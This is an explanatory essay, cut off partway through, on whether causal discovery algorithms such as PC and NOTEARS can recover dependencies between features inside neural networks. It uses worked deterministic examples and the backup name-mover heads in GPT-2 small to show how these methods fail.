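# Can causal discovery algorithms recover the structure linking features inside a neural network?

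## What causal discovery assumes, and what a network offers it

Causal discovery is the part of statistics that tries to infer which variables influence which from a table of measurements. It is most useful where experiments are expensive and passively collected data are plentiful, as in genetics and epidemiology. An algorithm takes the table and returns a graph whose arrows stand for direct causal influence. Researchers have recently begun to apply such algorithms to the internal values of a trained neural network, recorded while it processes text, in the hope that the arrows will show how the network arrives at its output. Whether they do depends on assumptions that statisticians framed for noisy natural systems, which are rather different from neural networks.

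### The forward pass and its features

A neural network of the usual kind is a stack of layers. An input enters as a list of numbers, each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last list is the output. One run through the stack is a forward pass, and the lists along the way are the activations. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, layer l computes

a(l) = σ(W(l) a(l−1) + b(l)),

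where W(l) is a matrix of weights fixed by training, b(l) is a list of offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of a(l) is a neuron. Language models add attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, but their forward pass has the same character: fixed functions in a fixed order.

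To ask which part of a network affects which, one first needs parts. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but the AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that they are not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an activation vector x with n entries becomes

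f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and then x ≈ W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The list f(x) has m entries, with m much larger than n. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once, so a small subset of the dictionary is enough to rebuild any one vector, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. This direction is a feature, and the matching entry of f(x) measures how strongly it is present.

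The case against using neurons as features has since weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that the neurons in a language model's perceptron layers are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. For causal discovery, then, a feature is any measurable unit of the network's internal state, whether or not a person can interpret it. It is usually an autoencoder direction and sometimes a single neuron.

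### A network as a structural causal model

The standard mathematical picture of a causal system is the structural causal model. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define it as a set of assignments

X_i := f_i(parents of X_i, U_i),

one for each variable, where the parents are the variable's direct causes and U_i is a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. The sign := matters, because the assignment runs one way only. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph.

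A network fits this picture almost too well. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a three-layer example:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2).

In a simple network with input X, hidden activations H1 and H2, and output Y, the causal graph is the chain X → H1 → H2 → Y, and the functions are the layers. In a textbook causal model, every variable has its own noise term U_i, but here the only random event is the draw of the input. For example, if H1 = 2X, H2 = ReLU(H1 − 3) and Y = −H2, an input of 4 always gives 8, 5 and −5. Recorded activations vary only because the inputs do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats the network and its input distribution as a pair that together define the causal model. The same weights produce different data when the inputs are arithmetic prompts than when they are poetry.

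An intervention sets an internal value by hand, replacing its assignment with a constant, and lets the rest of the computation run. With the input X at 1, the little network gives H1 = 2, H2 = 0 and Y = 0. Setting H1 to 8 changes Y to −5. Ablation is an intervention that disables a component, typically by setting it to zero. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it had on another input. Setting H1 to 8 is also a patch, because H1 is 8 when X is 4. If changing one feature in this way during a forward pass changes another, there is a computational dependency between them.

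Recordings made without any such interference are observational data, and they can mislead us about what causes what. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe two genes that have the same strong correlation with a trait. Knocking out gene A changes the trait because A causes it, but knocking out gene B has no effect because B only shares a cause with the trait. The correlations alone don't show which gene is the cause.

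### From graph to data

Correlations among many variables carry some causal information, and causal discovery relies on the link between graphs and patterns of independence. The graphs are usually directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which no route along the arrows returns to its start. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) illustrates the link with a five-variable graph whose arrows are A → B, A → C, B → D, C → D and D → E.

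D-separation is a rule for reading independences off such a graph. It uses every path between two nodes, regardless of which way the arrows point. A node is a collider on a path if the arrows on both sides of it point into it. Conditioning on a set of variables, which means holding their values fixed, blocks a path if the set contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. The set d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them. There are two paths between B and C. Conditioning on A blocks B ← A → C. The collider D blocks B → D ← C unless we condition on D or its descendant E. Conditioning on D opens the path because it can make B informative about C. For example, if D is the sum of B and C, someone who knows D and B can work out C.

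Under the causal Markov condition, every variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are fixed. Equivalently, d-separation in the graph implies independence in the data. In the example, E is independent of A, B and C once D is fixed. The condition holds in any acyclic model whose noise terms are independent.

Causal faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Nothing guarantees it. Averin and colleagues describe the classic violation, in which effects along different paths cancel. For example, suppose Y = 2X + noise and Z = 3Y − 6X + noise. X has an effect of −6 on Z directly and +6 through Y, so X and Z are statistically independent even though X causes Z. If Y is held fixed, each unit added to X lowers Z by six.

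Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no unrecorded variable, called a hidden confounder, causes two or more recorded ones. If L causes both Y and Z but nobody measured L, an algorithm that assumes sufficiency will add a false edge between Y and Z. A researcher who records two first-layer features of a network but not the input violates this assumption, because the input causes both features. A related algorithm, FCI, does not assume sufficiency and marks which edges are uncertain.

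Even when every assumption holds, the data may fit more than one graph. The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B, and they imply no other independence. They are therefore Markov equivalent, and independences in observational data can't distinguish them, however much data there is. The collider A → B ← C can be distinguished from them because it makes A and C independent, but dependent given B. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two parents are not joined by an edge.

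### From data to graph

The PC algorithm infers causal arrows from independences between variables. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced it in 1991, and its name comes from their first initials. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge whenever the pair tests as independent, first with nothing held fixed, then given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. For each deleted edge, it stores the set of variables held fixed in that test.

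With perfect tests on the five-variable graph, the algorithm starts with ten edges and removes none in the round with nothing held fixed. Holding one variable fixed removes B–C (given A) and the edges from E to A, B and C (given D). Holding two fixed removes A–D (given B and C). The five remaining edges are the correct ones.

The algorithm then orients the edges. It looks for three nodes in a row whose ends are not joined, and makes the middle node a collider if it is absent from the stored set that separated the ends. A alone separated B from C, so D becomes a collider, giving B → D ← C. The edge D–E must then point towards E, since an arrow from E into D would make a collider that the tests have excluded. No rule orients A–B or A–C, because the data fit B → A → C as well as they fit A → B and A → C.

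The independence tests are fragile. For continuous data the default is Fisher's Z, which takes the partial correlation r of two variables given a set S, computes √(n − |S| − 3) · |arctanh r| from n samples, and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. Zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence only under restrictive conditions, with linear Gaussian data as the standard case, and autoencoder features, which are zero on most inputs, are far from that case. Averin and colleagues point out that a missed dependence removes a true edge and can also spoil the orientation of neighbouring edges. In the cancelling example, this happens even with perfect tests. PC finds X and Z independent and deletes the edge between them. Because the separating set is empty, it then orients X → Y ← Z, so the output is missing one true edge and has another reversed.

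The number of tests PC runs can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours a variable has, so it is better suited to sparse graphs. The original version's output also depends on the order in which it processes the variables. A variant called PC-stable fixes this by updating the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round.

Score-based methods take the other road. They give each candidate graph a mark for how well it fits the data, and look for the best. The difficulty is the number of candidates. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen count 29,281 DAGs on five variables and about 4 × 10^18 on ten. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, avoided the search by turning the problem into one of smooth optimisation. Let X now be the whole data table, with n rows and d columns, and let W be a d × d matrix whose entry w_ij is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable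 j. Their method, NOTEARS, solves

minimise (1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁, subject to h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0.

The squared term measures how well each variable's proposed parents predict it. The L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute weights, pushes weak arrows to zero. The constraint forbids loops. W∘W is W with every entry squared, so positive and negative weights can't cancel, and each diagonal entry of its k-th power sums the weighted k-step paths from a node back to itself. The matrix exponential adds these up over all k, dividing by k! to keep the numbers manageable. Without loops, only the identity matrix contributes to the trace, which then equals d. For two variables with an arrow of strength a one way and b the other, h = 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if at least one of the arrows is absent.

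In practice the algorithm minimises the objective with a penalty on h, tightens the penalty until h falls below a tolerance, and then sets small weights to zero. The problem is not convex, so the algorithm may stop at a suboptimal solution. According to *Exploiting Non-Negativity in DAG Structure Learning* (2026), the gradient of the constraint vanishes at every DAG, which makes the optimisation awkward near the solutions.

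Zheng and colleagues note that their least-squares score does not need the faithfulness assumption, and the cancelling example partly supports this. Regressing Z on X and Y together recovers the coefficients −6 and 3, provided that Y has some variation that X does not determine. However, NOTEARS has trouble finding the direction of the arrows. *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (2021) showed that the output depends heavily on the scale of the variables, because explaining the variables that vary most reduces the squared error most.

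Changing a variable's units can reverse the inferred arrow, even with only two variables. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y = 2X + noise, where the noise has variance 1, so Y has variance 5. The arrow X → Y leaves 1 + 1 = 2 units of variance unexplained, while Y → X leaves 5 + 0.2 = 5.2, so the true direction scores better. If Y is divided by ten, as in a change from millimetres to centimetres, X → Y leaves 1.01 and Y → X leaves 0.25, and the arrow flips (setting the L1 penalty aside). Giving every variable the same variance doesn't solve the problem. *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023) confirms that methods of this family do poorly on standardised data, and adds cases where they fail even though variance rises along the causal order. The problem is relevant to autoencoder features because their variance is partly a convention. With a ReLU encoder, doubling a feature's encoder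 weights and offset and halving its decoder column changes the feature's variance but not the reconstruction.

### Three things called structure

If an algorithm returns an arrow from feature F to feature G, the arrow could correspond to any of three facts.

The structure could reflect the wiring, meaning the connections the architecture permits. In a multilayer perceptron, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Bleher (2026) observes in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that intervening on neurons one at a time just reproduces this architecture, which the code already specifies.

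The dependencies active on a particular set of inputs are more interesting. A neuron with large incoming weights may stay below its ReLU threshold on every sentence about cooking, in which case small upstream changes don't affect its output on those sentences. Bleher tests for such links by gradually suppressing a group of neurons and measuring which others shift. In a hand-built network with eight hidden neurons, which sorts points in the plane into four quadrants, the inputs from one quadrant yield ten links. The first four to appear join two first-layer detectors to a second-layer neuron in both directions, although the computation runs only from the first layer to the second. This happens because Bleher suppresses a neuron by changing the input, which shifts earlier neurons along with later ones. A link therefore shows that two neurons belong to the same active pathway, but not always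 that one feeds the other.

The arrow could also reflect relations between concepts in the text. Storms cause floods, so passages that mention storms tend to mention floods, and features for the two will be correlated even in a network that computes each directly from its own word. An algorithm that links them has found a real relation in the weather that is not a connection in the network. Causal representation learning looks for this sort of structure. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Position*, the field assumes that some unknown process produced the observed data from underlying variables, and tries to recover those variables and their relations. That aim is reasonable, but it differs from finding out how a model computes, even though both can use the same table of activations.

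Joshi and colleagues make a related point using the example of refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. Activations at some layer may predict refusal very well because that layer causes it, or because an earlier layer encodes another concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. Only an intervention can distinguish these two cases.

### What is unusual about a network

A neural network is more convenient to study than a cell or an economy. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah notes that one can record every neuron without noise on as many inputs as one likes, see all the connections and their weights, and easily ablate a neuron. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists full access and arbitrary interventions among the field's advantages over other sciences.

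Knowing the order of the layers, which statisticians call tiered background knowledge, helps causal discovery a good deal. If we know that A comes before B and B before C, only the chain from A to B to C remains of the three equivalent graphs. As *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) explains, tiers orient every edge that crosses from one tier to another. If A sat in an earlier layer than B and C in the five-variable graph, tiers would orient the two edges that PC left undirected. When all the variables sit in different layers, loops are impossible, so NOTEARS no longer needs its constraint against them and reduces to a separate penalised regression for each feature.

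*Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) notes that tiers do not affect which pairs are joined by an edge, so they cannot restore the edge that cancellation hid or remove one that a hidden confounder created. Tiers also do not order two features read from the same activation vector, because the network computes them in parallel.

Every part of a network can be measured, but an analysis of a few hundred features leaves out the rest, and any omitted feature can act as a hidden confounder. Sufficiency then fails because of which features the analyst chose to include.

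Although interventions on a network are easy, observational data is still useful, mainly because collecting it takes far less computation. Ablating each of 16,000 features in one layer, on each of 10,000 inputs, takes 160 million partial forward passes, while recording all the features takes only 10,000 forward passes. Joshi and colleagues also note that interventional evidence takes human labour to label outputs. An algorithm that got the arrows right from recordings would avoid most of this work, and one that got them roughly right could at least identify which interventions are worth running.

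### Two kinds of faithfulness

Interpretability researchers also use "faithfulness" in an unrelated sense, for how well a proposed circuit reproduces what the full model does. A circuit is the subgraph of a network's components that carries out a given behaviour. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that researchers often define circuit faithfulness ad hoc. It uses the ratio of the circuit's task score to the full model's, after subtracting from each the score with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit and the model do equally well. Unlike causal faithfulness, which has to be assumed of a distribution and a graph, circuit faithfulness is a property of an explanation and can be measured.

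A high score is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) says a circuit should also include every component the model uses for the task and be as sparse as possible. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) warns that a circuit may match the model on one input but compute a very different function on others.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small network in which an input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output Y is "A or B". Either node still gives the right answer when the other is ablated. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore all faithful to the model's behaviour, and preferring smaller circuits doesn't settle whether to pick {A} or {B}. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 shows that {B} is incomplete, because the model's output changes and that circuit's output does not. The same network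 also violates causal faithfulness. A and B always agree in the recordings, so A adds no information about Y once B is known, and an independence test wrongly deletes the arrow from A to Y.

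## A three-feature network whose wiring no recording can reveal

In the network with two identical copies of its input, an independence test deleted a true arrow, and one might hope that a better method would keep it. Three features are enough to show that the problem goes beyond any one method. Let A be an input feature that is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The first layer computes B = max(0, A − 1), which is a ReLU neuron with an offset of −1, and the second layer computes C = 2B. The causal graph is the chain A → B → C, and the recordings contain only four distinct rows:

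| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

### Running PC by hand

Every pair of features is dependent when nothing is held fixed. For example, if A is 3, B must be 2 and C must be 4. PC therefore keeps all three edges in its first round, then holds one feature fixed at a time.

A and B test as independent given C. B is always half of C (0, 1 or 2 when C is 0, 2 or 4), so once C is known, A can't add any information about B. A and C also test as independent given B, because C is always 2B, and so do B and C given A, because A determines them both.

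PC-stable runs all three tests before updating its lists of neighbours, so it deletes all three edges. The empty graph it returns implies that the features are independent. The first round of tests had already ruled this out, but PC has no step that checks the graph against those earlier results.

The original version updates the neighbour lists after every deletion. Suppose it takes A–B, A–C and B–C in that order. It tests A–B with C held fixed and deletes the edge. C still has B as a neighbour, so the algorithm tests A–C with B held fixed and deletes that edge too. B and C now have no other neighbours to hold fixed, so B–C survives. That edge is correct, but it survives only because it came last. If the columns are listed as B, A, C, the same program keeps A–C, and if they are listed as C, A, B, it keeps A–B.

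Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, found that PC's output on real data depends a good deal on the order of the variables. They ran PC on the expression levels of 5,361 yeast genes under 25 random orderings. Each run gave roughly 5,000 edges, of which about 2,000 appeared in at most half of the orderings. They attribute this to errors in tests on finite samples. With perfect tests, the order should make no difference as long as causal faithfulness holds. It does not hold in the three-feature network, where the order decides which edge survives even though every test is perfect.

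Knowing the order of the layers reduces the work to one test per pair, but it does not recover the wiring here. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) point out in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* that, when the order is known, an earlier variable has an arrow to a later one exactly when the two are dependent given everything else that precedes the later one. This rule correctly gives A → B. But A and C are independent given B, and B and C are independent given A, so the rule gives C no parent, even though either A or B alone predicts C perfectly.

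### Why this is not a coincidence

Glymour, who co-invented PC, accepts that the algorithm fails in cases like this. Baumgartner and Cassini had simulated PC's failure on deterministic systems and objected that it misses the edge from B to C when A determines B. In their reply, *How to Discover Composition with the PC Algorithm*, Glymour and Ramsey call this objection "entirely correct".

Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, define adjacency faithfulness, the part of causal faithfulness that fails here, as the requirement that two variables joined by an edge stay dependent whatever else is held fixed. Both true edges of the chain violate it, because A and B are independent when C is fixed, and B and C are independent when A is fixed.

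Determinism violates faithfulness without needing finely tuned weights. If the network computes C = 2.1B instead of 2B, or B has an offset of −0.7, all three independences remain. A violation caused by cancelling paths, by contrast, disappears when one weight changes slightly. The usual defence of faithfulness is that violations need this kind of coincidence. Marx and colleagues cite a proof that, in linear Gaussian and discrete systems without hidden confounders, the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random would almost never do so. The theorem still holds, because a system with no noise is itself a measure-zero case among all possible systems, but every ordinary forward pass is such a case. Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) say in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* that determinism always violates faithfulness.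 Their example is a chain X → Y → Z in which only Y is deterministic, which is enough to make Y and Z independent given X.

### The rival network

A second network has the same first layer, but a skip connection carries A past that layer, and the second layer computes C = 2 max(0, A − 1) directly from A. The causal graph is B ← A → C, so B has no effect on C. The recordings from the two networks match row for row.

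Intervening on B distinguishes the two networks. When A = 3, C is 4 in both. Setting B to 5 while keeping A at 3 raises C to 10 in the first network and leaves it at 4 in the second.

Any algorithm that uses only the recordings gets the same table from both networks, so it must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one. More data repeats the same four rows. Different inputs don't help, because the two formulas for C agree for every real value of A. The layer order doesn't help either, because B comes before C in both networks.

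This limit differs from Markov equivalence. If each feature had some noise of its own, recordings could distinguish the two graphs. The chain would make A and C independent given B but leave B and C dependent given A, while the rival would do the opposite. Without noise, both independences hold in both networks. A takes four values and B and C take three each, so there are 36 possible combinations, but only four ever occur. Finding out whether C depends directly on A or B requires a case where B differs from the value A normally gives it, such as A = 3 with B = 0. Neither network produces such a case when it runs normally.

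The two networks are also members of a larger family. Let the second layer compute

C = ReLU(t(2A − 2) + (1 − t)2B),

where t is any number that is not negative. The first network has t = 0 and the rival has t = 1. When A is at least 1, 2A − 2 equals 2B, so t makes no difference. When A is below 1, B is 0 and the first term is not positive, so C is 0. Every network in the family therefore gives the same recordings. The effect of B on C, however, varies a great deal. As long as C stays positive, raising B by one unit changes C by 2(1 − t), which is 2 in the first network, 1 when t is ½, and −2 when t is 2. The recordings don't even settle whether B raises or lowers C.

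### The linear version

Linear methods run into the same problem in a form that software sometimes reports as an error. Suppose that B = A/2, C = 2B, and A has variance 4. The covariance matrix of the three features has the rows (4, 2, 4), (2, 1, 2) and (4, 2, 4). All are multiples of one another, so the matrix is singular, which means that it has no inverse. The partial correlation of B and C given A, which PC's default test uses, is

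(r_BC − r_AB r_AC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_AC²)).

Every correlation here is 1, so this is 0/0. In practice rounding error may turn it into an arbitrary number.

Regression fails less visibly. Predicting C from A and B gives a perfect fit for any coefficients a and b with a + b/2 = 1. The pair (0, 2) describes a network in which C takes its input from B, (1, 0) describes one in which C takes its input from A, and (2, −2) fits just as well. An L1 penalty like the one in NOTEARS selects the pair with the smallest total absolute weight, which is (1, 0), so the recovered arrow runs from A to C even though C takes its input from B. If the analyst multiplies the recorded values of B by four, the pair with the smallest total becomes (0, ½), and the arrow runs from B to C instead.

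The original ReLU example is worse in one respect, because regression gives a definite answer there. B is not a linear function of A, so the only coefficients that reproduce C exactly are 0 on A and 2 on B. These coefficients are stable from sample to sample, but regression gives the same ones for the rival network, where they are wrong.

### Copies along the residual stream

In a language model a later feature usually depends on many earlier ones, so one feature rarely determines another exactly. Near-copies are a more common problem, and the cause is the way a transformer passes information between layers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream:

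x(l+1) = x(l) + the output of layer l.

Whatever one layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer changes it. Two sparse autoencoders trained separately on neighbouring layers can therefore learn features for almost the same direction, and the activations of those features will rise and fall together.

Suppose the earlier feature F has variance 1 and its copy one layer later is F′ = F + δ, where δ is independent of F and has variance 0.01. The correlation between F and F′ is then about 0.995. If a later feature G is linked to one of them, an analyst can tell which only from δ. In a regression of G on both, the coefficient on F′ has variance σ²/(0.01n), where n is the number of samples and σ² is the variance of the residual. If F′ had the same variance but were uncorrelated with F, the coefficient's variance would be about σ²/n. The analyst therefore needs about a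 hundred times as many samples for the same precision, and that number grows without limit as the variance of δ approaches zero.

With near-copies, more data does eventually help, provided that δ varies independently. Much of that variation comes from features the analyst has not recorded, which act somewhat like noise. Two requirements of causal discovery therefore conflict, because recording more features leaves fewer hidden confounders but also brings the conditioning set closer to determining everything downstream. The one-test rule is especially vulnerable to this problem because it conditions on every earlier recorded feature.

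Climate scientists have a similar difficulty with sea temperatures recorded at many points of a grid. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, give near-deterministic relations among such points as one reason not to treat each point as a separate cause. They recommend treating the group as a single vector-valued variable. For a network, that would mean merging F and F′ into one node. The graph could then no longer show which copy G reads, but the recordings gave little evidence of that anyway. A drawback is that independence tests on vectors are less reliable when the vectors have many entries.

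### Changing the separation rule

One remedy is to replace d-separation, which ignores determinism, with D-separation (capital D), which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 1990. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) explains that, under D-separation, conditioning on some variables also fixes every variable they functionally determine. *Bayes-Ball* (2013) gives a recursive rule for finding these variables. The rule starts with the set of variables held fixed, adds any deterministic variable whose parents are all in the set, and repeats until nothing changes. In the chain, fixing A adds B and then C.

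Unlike ordinary d-separation, D-separation therefore predicts that B and C are independent given A. But it does not predict that A and B are independent given C. That independence holds because halving C gives B. D-separation misses it because the rule only works from parents to children, and the graph doesn't show whether a function is invertible. For the rival network, D-separation predicts just one of the three independences in the data.

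Even a complete rule would not solve the main problem, because it would derive the independences in the data from a known graph, while causal discovery has to infer the graph from the independences. Mabrouk, Gonzales and colleagues (2014) observe in *An Efficient Bayesian Network Structure Learning Algorithm* that replacing d-separation with D-separation does not make the graph easier to learn. *Factored space models* (2024) offers a newer framework whose criterion gives the right independences even when variables are deterministically related. But B and C are the same functions of A in both networks, so both networks have the same independences.

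### Algorithms built for determinism

Discovery algorithms for deterministic systems mostly leave out the tests that determinism makes uninformative. Mabrouk and colleagues describe one such rule, by Luo, which joins two variables if they are dependent given every set that determines neither of them. In the three-feature network, each feature determines at least one of the other two, so the only usable tests are those that condition on nothing. All three pairs are dependent in those tests, so the rule joins every pair. For either network, two of the resulting edges are true and one is false.

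Tetrad, a widely used causal discovery package, includes *PCD*, a variant of PC that also skips misleading tests. According to its manual page, PCD works only if the determinism is detectable. The page describes the danger as spurious edges, whereas plain PC on A, B and C loses true edges.

Mabrouk and colleagues try to remove the surplus edges. Their algorithm skips a test if either variable has zero conditional entropy, meaning that the variables held fixed determine it. Afterwards it removes the edge between X and Y if some set of variables determines X and every variable in that set is already joined to Y. The method assumes that the variables that determine another variable are its parents. But A and B each determine C. If the algorithm takes B as C's parent, it removes A–C and returns the first network, but if it takes A, it removes B–C and returns the rival network.

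A method by Lemeire and colleagues, which Mabrouk and colleagues also describe, comes closest to a correct diagnosis. It looks for information equivalence, which holds when two variables both depend on a third but each becomes independent of it given the other. A and B are related to C in this way. When the algorithm detects the equivalence, it does not delete the edge, so it at least leaves the ambiguity in place. But Mabrouk and colleagues found that the tests often fail to detect such equivalences on real samples.

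Score-based search does not rely on deleting edges one test at a time, but its guarantee does not cover the three-feature network. Li and colleagues prove that, given enough data and some mild conditions, an exact search over all graphs finds the right Markov equivalence class if that class is the unique sparsest one consistent with the Markov condition. This requirement is weaker than faithfulness, and many systems with some deterministic variables satisfy it. In the three-feature network, however, three classes tie for sparsest. All pairs are dependent, so a graph needs at least two edges, and the three classes with two edges have A, B or C in the middle. Layer order rules out the one with C in the middle, which leaves the first network and its rival.

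Exact search is slow, so Li and colleagues also propose a faster method, DGES. It first finds clusters of variables that determine one another, then runs a greedy search with adjusted rules, and then runs an exact search only on the clusters and their neighbours. The usual score includes the logarithm of the leftover noise variance. This logarithm goes to minus infinity when a variable has no noise, so Li and colleagues add a small constant to prevent that.

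One test used five variables from US census data on 3,000 people: age, sex, occupation, annual income, and adjusted annual income, which was annual income times a constant. PC connected the two incomes to each other but to none of the other variables. DGES restored the missing connections, but it linked occupation to one income and age and sex to the other. Because each income is an exact multiple of the other, the data give no basis for this split.

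The guarantee for DGES covers only edges that involve at least one variable with its own noise. If the recordings of a network include the input, every later feature is deterministic, so the guarantee covers no edges between those features. The current implementation in causal-learn is more limited still. It finds clusters from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, so it detects only linear relations, and it skips the exact search by default. On A, B and C, it would put B and C in a cluster because C = 2B and force an edge between them, which is correct for the first network but not for the rival.

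Most causal discovery methods require each variable to have its own independent source of randomness. For linear models, Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, require only that an effect contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. A variable may then be the exact sum of two others, as long as those two vary separately. Some features of a network may meet this condition, because inputs differ in many ways at once. The three-feature network does not meet it, because the draw of A is the only source of randomness in all three features.

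### Inferring direction from the shape of the data

Information-geometric causal inference does not require noise. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) considers two variables with Y = f(X), where f is invertible, and assumes that f is independent of the distribution of X. The distribution of Y and the inverse of f then appear related in a way that would be unlikely if Y caused X.

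For example, suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y = f(X) = X². The values of Y are concentrated near 0, where the inverse function √Y is steepest. If Y were the cause, that match would be a coincidence. The test rescales both variables to run from 0 to 1 and averages log |f′(X)|. Here the average is log 2 − 1, or about −0.31, and a negative number means that X causes Y. Swapping X and Y gives +0.31.

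The method can't determine a causal direction for any pair among A, B and C. It needs an invertible function, and two values of A both give B = 0 and therefore C = 0, which rules out A–B and A–C. The relation between B and C is invertible, but rescaling turns C = 2B into the identity. The logarithm of the identity's slope is zero everywhere, so the method can't choose a direction. Daniušis and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't decide when the function is too simple. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) limits the method's practical use to relations with little noise and strong non-linearity.

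The method has two further problems that apply to neural networks in general. First, layer order already gives the direction between features in different layers. We still need to know whether C takes its input from A or B, and *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (Janzing, Steudel and colleagues, 2014) describes the method as one for just two variables. Second, the method's central assumption, that a function and the distribution of its input are independent, is doubtful here because training adjusts a network's functions to the data it receives.

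### Adding noise

Supplying the missing noise lets the analyst tell the two networks apart. Suppose that during each forward pass the analyst randomly adds 1 or −1 to B before the second layer reads it. B now varies even when A is fixed. With A fixed, C changes with B in the first network but stays constant in the rival. The one-test rule from before then recovers both graphs. It finds B → C and no arrow from A to C in the first network, and A → C and no arrow from B in the rival.

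If the noise in B were ±0.1 instead of ±1, B would still reveal max(0, A − 1) exactly. In the rival network, C would then be constant given B, and the rule would miss the true arrow from A to C. Without the layer order, PC would also need noise in C, because in the first network C would otherwise reveal B exactly, and PC would delete A–B. With noise in both B and C, each feature has the separate source of randomness that most discovery methods assume.

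But larger noise takes the network away from its normal behaviour. When A is 0, the added −1 makes B equal to −1, a value a ReLU neuron never produces. A dependency that appears only at such values may not affect how the network processes ordinary text.

The noise also has to enter while the network is running. Adding random numbers to the recorded values of B afterwards would change both tables in the same way, leaving the two networks indistinguishable. Adding noise during the run is a series of small random interventions on B, so the resulting data are no longer observational. This can require fewer forward passes than ablating features one at a time, because an analyst can disturb many features in the same pass.

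## Backup heads in GPT-2: dependencies that cancel or stand in for one another

In the three-feature network, adding noise to B was enough to distinguish the true wiring from the alternative. But even when every feature has its own noise, a dependency can stay hidden because two effects oppose each other or one component takes over from another. Researchers have found both patterns in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

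### The heads that copy a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Mary and John go to a shop and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Over 100,000 sentences this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

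GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head reads from earlier positions in the text and adds a vector to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name has appeared twice, and others use this signal to steer the final heads away from the repeated name. Three of the final heads, the name movers, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit, while two more, the negative name movers, attend to the same name and lower it.

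Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now strongly and directly influenced the output, and Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of the eight already resembled name movers, and two copied both names about equally.

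The negative heads also contribute to this recovery. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that when earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text, a negative head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. Removing the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the negative heads lower the logit less. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the removal, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase. Backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops.

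Each name mover directly raises the correct name's logit but also lowers it through later heads, by strengthening the negative heads and suppressing the backup heads. Removing the name movers removes all these effects, which nearly cancel out.

### How opposing paths hide a cause

The cancelling example from the first section has the same shape. With new labels, it is

B = 2A + noise, C = 3B − 6A + noise.

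The covariance of A and C is zero, because it equals the variance of A times (2 × 3 − 6). So A and C are uncorrelated even though A causes C both directly and through B.

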